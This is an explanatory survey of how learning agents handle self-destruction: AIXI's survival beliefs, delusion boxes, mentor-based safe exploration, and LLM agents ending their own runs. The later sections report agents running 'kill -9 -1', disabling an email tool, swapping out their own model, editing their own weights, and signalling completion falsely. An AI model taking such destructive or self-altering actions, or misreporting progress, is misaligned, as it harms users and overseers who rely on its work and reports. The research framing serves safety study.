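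Ring and Orseau also give the agent a "delusion box", which can overwrite its observations before it receives them. An agent that maximises reward sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. After that, it can lose reward only if something changes its program. They conclude that it behaves exactly like a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program. It protects itself even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. An agent that seeks knowledge also protects its program, but to meet its goal it must keep encountering things it didn't predict.

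Ring and Orseau make the argument for a simplified case with only one possible replacement program, which always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to show zero. Hibbard notes that their arguments about the box are not complete proofs. The survival result also concerns an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way, but that agent would first have to learn what can destroy it.

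In another of their examples, whenever a survival agent takes action 0, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. The agent eventually stops taking action 0 for good, so it would never find out if the danger later disappeared. It can learn to avoid the action only because each deletion is temporary, since no agent would remain to learn from a permanent one.

### Why survivors come to expect safety

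Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about what AIXI learns from staying alive. They call an environment safe if the chance of death is zero after every possible history, and risky otherwise. They assume that the environment's probabilities are computable.

Theorem 9 covers safe environments, where the true probabilities of the next percept add up to 1. As AIXI gathers experience, its predictions approach these probabilities, so the probability missing from its predictions, which represents death, correctly shrinks to zero.

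For risky environments, the proofs compare the true environment with a safe twin, which rescales the percept probabilities to add up to 1. For the robot walking along the ledge, which had a 0.1 chance of death, the twin raises the chance of observing the platform from 0.7 to about 0.78 and the yard from 0.2 to about 0.22. Each observation is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely in the safe twin.

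Each survived step is therefore evidence for the safe twin. Only the robot's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and then no agent would remain to update its beliefs. More generally, by Theorem 10, AIXI's belief in the true, risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe twin, and it falls every time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it. AIXI therefore becomes more confident that it is safe as it survives more danger. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI sees only the histories in which it is still alive.

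Theorem 11 shows that, whatever actions AIXI takes, its estimate of the chance of death at the next step tends to zero with probability 1, even though the environment is risky. The proof adds up the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin over an endless history. This sum is at most ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin. Because the sum is finite, AIXI's predictions must converge to the twin's. The proof depends on how AIXI weights programs by length, so it does not cover every agent that averages over hypotheses.

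Under a constant 10% risk per step, no agent reaches that limit. About one in eight agents survives 20 steps, and about one in 38,000 survives 100. Theorem 10 matters more in such an environment because it applies from the first step.

Under both theorems, AIXI can still believe that some actions would kill it. Martin and colleagues give an example with one action that is always safe and another, jumping off a cliff, that is certain to kill. AIXI never jumps, and everything it observes along the safe path is equally likely whether or not the cliff is deadly, so its belief about the cliff never changes. It can become certain that it will go on living while still believing that the jump would kill it.

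### Whether the update is a mistake

Suppose an agent begins by giving equal probability to two hypotheses. On the first its environment is safe, and on the second each step carries a 10% risk of death. The chance of surviving 20 steps is 1 on the safe hypothesis and 0.9^20, or about 0.122, on the risky one. After 20 survived steps, the probability of the risky hypothesis is

0.122 / (1 + 0.122), or about 11%.

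The agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1.1%. If the risky hypothesis is true, the real chance is still 10%.

Whether this is an error depends on which agents one counts. If 1,000 robots start in safe environments and 1,000 in risky ones, then after 20 steps all of the first group and about 122 of the second are still working. About 11% of these 1,122 survivors are in risky environments, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being in one. The update therefore follows correctly from the prior, the probabilities the agent started with.

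Under the safe hypothesis, the agent was certain to survive, while under the risky one it had only a 12% chance, so its survival is evidence for safety. This holds even though an agent that checks will always find itself alive, because the agent existed before the risk and might not have been there to check.

The problem arises when the prior is wrong. If nine robots in ten work in risky environments, about 52% of the survivors are in danger, but each still estimates its own chance of being in danger at 11%. A surviving robot's own experience will not correct this estimate, so a designer who underestimates the risk at the start can't count on that experience to reveal the mistake.

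The update can also lead similar agents to opposite decisions. Suppose a railing removes all the risk for one step and is worth its price only if the chance of death is above 3%. A robot that starts with a 5% estimate buys the railing. It learns nothing from surviving while protected, so its estimate stays at 5% and it keeps buying. A robot that happened to survive the first 20 steps without a railing has lowered its estimate to 1.1%, so it won't buy one.

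The deaths of others can supply the missing evidence. If the robot sees an identical robot die on the same platform, it can rule out the hypothesis that the platform is safe for everyone, but not that it is itself an exception. Suppose it gives a 95% chance to sharing the 10% risk and a 5% chance to being exempt. After surviving 20 steps, it still gives about a 70% chance to being in danger, compared with 11% for the robot that saw no deaths. After 40 steps, this falls to about 22%. Seeing more robots die doesn't help, because their deaths are equally likely under both remaining hypotheses.

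Writers disagree about how much AIXI could learn in this way. Bensinger argues that it can't class itself with other agents, because it has no hypothesis that contains AIXI. One commenter adds that AIXI would not learn of death even by watching an identical twin be destroyed, because its own data would continue and the event would be just one more observation. Another commenter responds with a stronger test in which several AIXI-like machines read each other's observations and rewards, so each can see what happens to the data when an anvil hits another machine. To learn from this, a machine would only need a program that treats its own camera and reward sensor like all the others. A program that made an exception for the machine's own camera and sensor might be longer and so have less weight.

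### Beliefs about death that the prior settles

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which is set by the universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) that runs it. AIXI's definition doesn't specify which machine to use, so the designer's choice can determine what AIXI believes about death before it has observed anything.

Upbringing can have a similar effect. Hutter suggests that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to expect heaven (the maximum reward forever), and probably would not if it expected hell (the minimum reward forever). If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent assigns probability p to heaven and 1 − p to hell, dying is worth p per step on average. An agent whose life averages 0.6 per step therefore prefers death if p is above 0.6. But in the semimeasure model, death is always worth zero.

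The defender in Bensinger's dialogue suggests making AIXI safer by starting it in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger objects that a fear strong enough to keep AIXI from ever testing this expectation might also frighten it away from harmless actions. A weaker fear might not survive the evidence that people had simply put AIXI in a simulator.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how far the threat of hell, meaning permanent zero reward, can control AIXI's behavior. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, they build an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then give this environment most of the weight in AIXI's prior and call the result a dogmatic prior.

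How strongly AIXI avoids deviating from the policy depends on a number ε. The prior gives the punishing environment weight 1/(1 + ε) and the original mixture of hypotheses weight ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, these are about 0.91 and 0.09. Deviating earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the others, so it is worth at most 0.09 on average. AIXI will therefore keep to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1, even if some other action would actually earn 1 for ever. Experience doesn't change the two weights, because both parts of the prior make identical predictions as long as AIXI follows the policy.

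An agent with a dogmatic prior can fear hell without being cautious about death, because the theorem covers any computable policy, including one that walks a robot off a ledge. If the original hypotheses give walking forward an expected value above 0.1, perhaps because the robot has never seen a fall, the dogmatic prior makes it take the fatal step for fear of what would happen if it stopped.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime, under which every action seems equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the platform to the ledge. The construction is artificial because its shortest program has to be longer than the number of steps in the agent's lifetime. Both results prove that bad priors exist, but not that a sensible choice of universal machine would produce one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the dogmatic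 prior to sets of hypotheses that do not include their own average, by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted copy that punishes deviation.

Leike and Hutter suggest that extra exploration could ease the problem by making AIXI try actions that its prior rules out. However, an agent that tries every action will also try those that end its ability to act.

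## Exploration that ends in a trap

A learning agent learns what its actions do by trying them, and some may be irreversible. Most proofs that a learning algorithm works avoid this problem by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent can always get back to where it was. Without that assumption, an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventually optimal behaviour will usually destroy or incapacitate itself. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that can hold when a person or a trusted program helps the agent.

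### Why theory assumes that mistakes can be undone

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between the reward it earns and the reward the best policy would have earned. They usually aim for sublinear regret, which means the average regret per step shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

In an ergodic environment, an agent can try everything and still earn close to the maximum average reward in the long run, because it can recover from any mistake and loses only the reward it would have earned in the meantime. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point per step but earns nothing during the 50 steps it needs to recover from a mistake. After a thousand mistakes it has lost 50,000 points, which is half of what it could earn in 100,000 steps but only 5% of what it could earn in a million.

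A trap removes this limit on the loss from a mistake. In the pair of environments from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can't tell which of two actions leads into a trap. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses half of the available reward on average, however long the run. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

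Some researchers avoid the problem by returning the agent to the start after each episode. Others leave the traps in place but compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current position. An agent in a trap then has no further regret, because no agent could do better from there. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* notes that algorithms designed to do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

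Some results need less than full ergodicity. Baumann and colleagues describe work that allows some policies to get stuck in bad regions but still rules out traps, because it assumes the agent can get from any state to the region where the best policy operates.

An agent can also ruin itself without any single fatal step in a non-ergodic process, where the average over all possible runs differs from what a single run tends to yield over time. In one example, an agent starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average over all possible runs grows by 5% per toss, to about 13,000 points after 100 tosses, but a run with 50 heads and 50 tails ends with about half a point. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, also ended with less than they started with.

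Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption of ergodicity with another common simplification, that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms that assume a bell curve often do only slightly worse on real noise, but an algorithm that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a dangerous environment, because the assumption rules out catastrophe.

### What asymptotic optimality requires

No algorithm can avoid every trap unaided, so one might settle for an agent that eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen and colleagues study two versions of this goal, with rewards between 0 and 1 and policy values scaled to the same range.

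An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its policy tends to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero. An agent that makes a poor choice only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can meet the weak standard but not the strong one, because its mistakes become rarer but never stop.

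Both definitions measure the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy from the agent's current position. Once a robot has wrecked itself, both policies have a value of zero, so the gap is zero and the robot counts as optimal. This makes asymptotic optimality much weaker than sublinear regret measured from the start of the run, but an agent that meets it is still in serious danger.

### Why an optimal agent tries everything

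The theorem concerns events that are "accessible infinitely often", meaning that some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed positive probability. For example, a robot might keep returning to the edge of its platform, where three steps forward would give it a 1% chance of falling. If no such opportunity keeps recurring, the event "becomes inaccessible".

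The proof also relies on the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not near-maximum reward almost all the time.

Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The proof runs as follows:

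1. Choose any computable plan of fixed length and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out the plan from that situation only seven times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent completes the plan an eighth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A computer program could produce this environment, so the agent has to do well in it too.
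3. The agent never makes the eighth attempt, so both environments look the same to it and it acts the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, the agent therefore keeps passing up a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap never closes. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often.
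5. If destruction remains accessible, one of these plans has at least some fixed chance of causing it. At 1% per attempt, the chance of surviving 1,000 separate attempts is about 0.004%, and over infinitely many attempts it is zero.

For plans longer than one step, the proof builds up one step at a time, because the agent can reach the reward immediately only when one step of the plan remains.

A similar theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents requires the situation to recur in a positive fraction of all steps. The event then happens or stops being accessible that regularly.

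Cohen and colleagues don't need to define destruction, because the theorem covers every event. If destruction becomes inaccessible before it happens, they call the agent incapacitated. They wouldn't call a chess program incapacitated, because it never had the means to destroy itself.

The danger comes from requiring good performance in every computable environment, including absurd ones where the eighth fall off a ledge leads to paradise. The argument would not apply if a designer could rule out such environments in advance. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle questions like one that a researcher recalls from childhood, when he wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

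### How quickly exploration has to slow down

Suppose a robot steps off a fatal ledge with probability 1/t at step t, starting at t = 2. Its chance of surviving through step T is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (T − 1)/T, which equals 1/T. Only one robot in a thousand survives through step 1,000, and in the long run none survives. If the probability of stepping off is 1/t² instead, the chance of surviving through step T is (T + 1)/(2T), so half of the robots survive forever.

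The outcomes differ because the risks 1/t add up to infinity, while the risks 1/t² add up to about 0.64. Making each attempt less dangerous doesn't make the first sum finite. If only one fall in ten is fatal, a robot on the 1/t schedule has about a 10% chance of surviving ten billion steps, but its chance of surviving forever is still zero.

On the slower schedule, half of the robots survive because they never step off the ledge. If there were a soft landing and a large reward below, the same half would never find the reward. Even a robot that survived its falls would step off only about 0.64 times on average in an infinite lifetime, which is too few to guarantee that it learns what stepping off does. A robot on this schedule therefore can't be asymptotically optimal in every environment.

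Even the 1/t schedule explores too little in some environments, such as Cohen and colleagues' example of a feature that appears at increasingly rare moments. If a gate opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a robot that tries the open gate with probability 1/t will make one attempt on average in an infinite lifetime, and about 29% of such robots will never try it.

An agent may stop exploring if it weighs the benefits of exploration against the reward it could lose. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until an unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 1/4 probability that action 1 already gives 1 and a 1/2 probability that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets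 nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent keeps taking action 0. If action 1 starts giving 1 at step 150, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

AIXI can stop exploring in the same way, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues regard this behaviour as reasonable, given their theorem.

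### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which aims only to do at least as well in the long run as a mentor. The mentor could be a person or a program that the designers trust. Mentee never explores on its own. At each step, it either takes the action it expects to earn the most reward or lets the mentor choose.

Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and mentor policies. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects the mentor's actions to change these probabilities substantially. Expected information gain measures this change in bits. An agent that knows nothing about how often a lever pays out expects to gain about 0.28 bits from its first pull, but only about 0.007 bits from one more pull after it has made 100.

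Mentee considers lessons of every length. If V is the expected information gain from m steps of mentoring, lessons of that length contribute about

1/(m(m + 1)) × min(1, ηV/m)

to the probability of deferring, where η is a constant that the designer chooses. For example, if η is 0.1 and a one-step lesson has an expected gain of 2 bits, such lessons add 1/2 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. For longer lessons, Mentee averages the right-hand factor over the last m steps. This keeps the probability of deferring up during a promising lesson, so the mentor has a chance to finish it.

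If the true environment and the mentor's policy are among Mentee's hypotheses and its planning horizon doesn't grow without limit, its probability of deferring tends to zero, and the value of its policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. If the probability of deferring kept returning above some fixed level, Mentee would gain unlimited information, which is impossible because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, and it changes its own policy if that policy earns less.

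Neither guarantee ensures that Mentee survives. It could generalise badly and destroy itself with an action it expected to be rewarding. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's current position, so a Mentee that has destroyed itself still does as well as the mentor would from the same position. Plaut and colleagues make this criticism of several guarantees that measure performance relative to an agent's earlier errors.

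Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave 1 point with probability 0.75. An agent that steps blindly into four new cells has about a 41% chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

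Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The three agents had no mentor, so the experiment shows the value of help in a dangerous environment, but not whether information gain is the best rule for deciding when to ask for it.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

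In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can delegate any step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Each of the agent's hypotheses combines a model of the environment with a model of how the advisor behaves in it. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if every hypothesis still under consideration gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise, it delegates.

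This check works because Kosoy requires the advisor never to enter a trap. So if the advisor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, the action is not a trap under any of them. Suppose the robot knows that there is a ledge on its left or its right, but not which. No action passes the check, so the robot delegates to the advisor. When the advisor steps right, the robot learns that the ledge is on the left.

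The advisor must also have more than some minimum probability ε of taking a long-term optimal action in every state. This requirement is weak enough that even an advisor who acts at random can meet it where all actions are safe. An agent that delegated every step might therefore perform badly, but Kosoy proves that her agent approaches optimal performance as it becomes more patient. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the bound on regret (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the agent's planning horizon 100 times longer lowers the regret bound by a factor of about 3.2 and raises the number of delegations by about the same factor.

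Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this one counts the loss from falling into a trap, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start. But it applies only when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite. Ten times as many hypotheses make the regret bound more than 30 times larger. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor in advance. The regret bound includes the small risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis as too improbable and then treats a trap as safe.

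### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to finite sets. Its agent collects hypotheses about the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those hypotheses is highest.

Suppose a robot has three hypotheses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The usual route has a value of 0.5 under all three. A shortcut has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, because under the last hypothesis it destroys the robot. An agent that averages over the hypotheses values the shortcut at 0.78 and takes it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 also takes the shortcut, because it ignores the last hypothesis. With β = 0.95, the agent includes the last hypothesis, so the shortcut's worst case is 0 and the agent takes the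 usual route.

Since pessimism discourages exploration, this agent also has a mentor. The agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the estimate is 0.9, the worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 20%. It also defers whenever all its policies have a worst-case value of zero.

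As with Mentee, the agent's value at least matches the mentor's in the limit, and its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter add a safety guarantee that, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event, but the agent's set of hypotheses must include programs that can detect it.

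The proof uses a twin of the true environment that gives zero reward forever once the event happens. Until then, both environments make the same predictions, so no experience can lower the twin's probability relative to the true environment's. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the agent's hypotheses, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another action or defer to the mentor.

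This partly answers Bensinger's worry that AIXI would give too little weight to the hypothesis that an anvil could end its experience. The pessimistic agent judges actions by the worst case instead of an average, so even a hypothesis with a very small weight can affect its choice. However, β may have to be extremely close to 1. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the twin relative to it. If c is one in a million and w is 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs 1 − β to be no more than one in ten billion. Letting the mentor choose all the actions at first would help, because the agent would then start choosing its own actions with a larger weight on the true environment.

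The mentor has to avoid the catastrophe but doesn't have to recognise it. Cohen and Hutter consider this an advantage over a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions, since people may avoid some complicated sequences of actions without knowing that those sequences are dangerous. The agent can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

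The pessimism behind this guarantee makes the agent avoid unprecedented good events as well as bad ones. The agent is also intractable unless its set of hypotheses is very simple, and there is no bound on how long it takes to stop relying on the mentor.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Another approach replaces probabilities over possible worlds with a measure of how similar two situations are. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

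The bound on the agent's risk depends on "local generalization", the assumption that using the mentor's advice for one situation in another reduces safety by at most a constant L times the distance between the two. The bound grows in proportion to L, which may have to be large. Suppose stepping forward is safe 31 centimetres from a cliff edge and fatal at 29. If the agent describes its situation only by distance from the edge, safety falls from 1 to 0 over 2 centimetres, so L must be at least 0.5 per centimetre. A better description would treat the two positions as far apart, which would allow a smaller L.

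Local generalization alone isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help on a vanishing fraction of steps, its worst-case probability of catastrophe can approach 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others.

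For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses in the rest, it will be wrong about 450,000 times and have roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. The agent asks the mentor on a small, random share of steps, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. If the distance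 threshold is adjusted to the length of the run, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor tend to zero as runs get longer.

That result covers only survival, and an agent could survive by doing nothing useful. The researchers left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with traps and no resets, and Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can. They define regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so falling into a trap counts against the agent for the rest of the run. Under similar assumptions, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help both tend to zero, even with infinitely many states.

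The proof reuses the guarantee about catastrophe. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on them, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The researchers choose functions that represent the chances of moving to particular states. This lets them bound both the reward the agent loses by reaching states different from the mentor's and the reward it loses by acting differently in the same states.

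The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent approaches optimal performance with a mediocre advisor, but it needs a finite set of states that it can eventually learn about one by one. In both cases, the mentor or advisor has to be available whenever the agent asks. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

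The number of features needed to describe a situation, n, largely determines how long the agent depends on its mentor. In the 2025 result, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 2)) over a run of T steps. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to 10% after 10,000 steps with one feature, but only after 10^22 steps with ten.

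## How language-model agents end their own runs

A language model learns about crashes, kill commands and deleted files from its training text, so an agent built on one can recognise many dangers without trying them. It can still end its own run by mistake, because it may know exactly what a command does without knowing which program on the computer is running the agent.

### What keeps the agent running

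In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) combined with prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The control logic is an ordinary program that runs a loop.

Suppose someone asks such an agent to restart a frozen website. The controlling program sends the model the request, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text that specifies a command, such as one that lists the running programs. The controlling program runs the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. The model keeps no memory of the task between calls, so each reply depends on what the controlling program sends.

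The agent's own commands can damage most of what this loop needs.

| What the agent loses | Effect on the run |
|---|---|
| The controlling program | The loop stops. The model may still serve other users, but nothing calls it for this task. |
| The process or computer that hosts the controlling program | The controlling program stops too. |
| The credential that gives access to the model | The controlling program still runs but receives no next action. |
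| A credential for a tool or another computer | The agent still acts but can't affect whatever the credential gave access to. |
| Context, the text that the model receives at each call | The agent may forget its task or repeat failed attempts. |
| Stored memory | The current run can continue, but later runs start without the agent's notes. |

These losses are often less final than a robot's fall. If the controlling program saved the history, a person can restart the program, and the model then receives the same text it would have received without the interruption. The agent can't restart itself once its loop has stopped.

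### How a normal run stops

Most runs end because the controlling program stops calling the model. The program may stop at a step limit or after its own check, such as whether a website that was down is responding again. It may also stop based on the model's reply. Some programs stop at an agreed phrase, such as "final answer". Others treat any reply without a tool call as the last one, so a model that pauses to explain its plan can end its run by accident. A program can also give the model a tool whose only effect is to declare the task finished.

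Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, note that many agent frameworks, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, let the model's signals help decide when to stop. The controlling program could check for completion instead, but developers would have to write a separate check for each task. In one example, an agent had to repair a slow phone connection so that it reached at least 200 megabits per second. The model made the completion call when the measured speed was 27.5, and the run stopped. The call was the same as it would have been after a success, as with the termination signal in *Gymnasium*.

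Wang and colleagues tested how well models track their progress, using a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers. The agents had to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task, and the researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag at more than 90% of checkpoints before they had changed anything and at more than 87% after the task was complete, but at only 6% to 12% in between.

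Most of these errors would not have stopped a run early. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already passed, while 10% to 18% were for completion. Some newer models had trouble at the end of a task. After the researchers removed formatting that made GPT-6 Astra's tags unreadable to their software, its tags were right at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48% of those after completion. A program that relied on such tags might keep the agent working on a finished task, and further actions could undo a good result.

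The tags did not control the runs in this test, so these figures are not rates of premature stopping. Wang and colleagues also found that models' reports could change when the conditions for continuing changed, even if progress on the task stayed the same. They conclude that frameworks should not rely on a model's reports alone to control a task.

### Accidents with processes and tools

Programmers sometimes clear a frozen web application by killing every running program named "node", after Node.js, the software that runs many such applications. Some coding editors also use Node.js, so an agent that gives this command inside one of them can kill the editor and its own controlling program along with the application. The evidence for such accidents is anecdotal. One user reported that a whole editor crashed after a command of this kind, but included no log of what the agent was trying to do.

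In a crash like that, the agent clearly wasn't separated from its host, because its command could reach the process that kept it running. It may also not have known that its host used Node.js. An agent without that knowledge has a small version of the anvil problem, since it can predict what happens to every process on the list but doesn't know that one of them is its own. Telling the agent which process hosts it would fill that gap, but would help less if the agent already knew and failed to consider it when choosing the command.

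Schmalbach's *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* recounts a better-documented case, which OpenAI described on July 20, 2026. An unnamed internal model found that every command it ran was hanging and that many file searches were stuck. It then tried to kill every process it had permission to signal, but the command timed out and killed nothing.

The "-9" in the command selects a signal that a process cannot catch, block or ignore, so the targets would have had no chance to save their work. The "-1" selects every process the sender has permission to signal, except the system's first process and the sender itself. The command would still have killed the agent's controlling program if that program ran as a separate process under the same account and in the same isolated environment. If the controlling program ran on another machine and only sent commands in, the agent could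 have lost its work in progress but continued its run.

The model had already found the stuck searches, so it could have tried to kill only those. That suggests it paid too little attention to what else the command would kill, although the choice of command can't show whether it understood this. Better separation would have limited the damage in either case. OpenAI rated the incident low in severity and listed it among those its new safeguards missed in a test. It did not say how often such incidents occur.

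An agent can also disable one of its own tools on purpose. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that wanted to protect confidential information in an email but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email client without properly checking that the information was gone. The agent kept running but could no longer use email, so it was incapacitated for one range of outcomes. Separating the agent from its host would not have helped, because the agent was supposed to control the email client.

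### Agents that replace or alter their own model

An agent can also remove the model that chooses its actions while its run continues. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports a test by Irregular, an AI security lab. An agent assigned to fix an application replaced the application's underlying model, which was also the model running the agent. The source is a news report of the lab's findings, which is weaker evidence than a published log.

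If the agent didn't know that it shared a model with the application, the replacement was an accident, much like killing its own editor. If it did know, it accepted a successor in order to finish the job. Telling the agent which model it runs on would prevent only the accident, so the two explanations call for different remedies.

Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolated environments, offers a "model picker" that gives an agent one tool for switching to another model on an approved list and a second for returning to the default. A developer might use it to send simple requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model. The agent as a whole can reverse the switch, but the original model depends on the new one to use the return tool.

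Whether replacing the model ends the original agent depends on what counts as the agent. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, the model is only one component of the agent, so one could say that the same agent continues with a new part. But a different model will often choose differently given the same history, in which case the old policy has stopped acting even though the run continues. The replacement is not death under either of Martin and colleagues' formal models, because observations keep arriving and the agent's actions still affect them. It would presumably be a failure for Ring and Orseau's survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program.

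Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, took 18 conversation histories from agents running on six models and had each of the six models continue every history. He then asked each agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). A model continuing another model's history was therefore rating "itself" based on what the other model had written.

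GPT-5 gave an average rating of 1.0 when it continued histories it had produced and 3.7 when it continued histories from Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 7.3 when it continued GPT-5's histories and 8.3 when it continued its own. These ratings are poor evidence about whether any of the agents had experiences, since the models disagreed widely about the same histories. They do show that changing an agent's model can sharply change how it describes itself, even when its memories stay the same. The history also had an effect, since GPT-5 gave higher ratings with Claude's histories than with its own.

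A model can replace itself more directly by editing its own weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at six US universities. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights a copy of those weights, some graded answers to mathematics problems and a workspace for writing code. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. In one set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

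Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. A model that made a bad edit to its only copy might be unable to fix the mistake, because the damaged model would have to do the repair. The experiment avoided this problem by starting each session from the original weights. The work had not gone through peer review, and it covered one family of models and mostly mathematics tasks.

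### Giving an agent permission to leave

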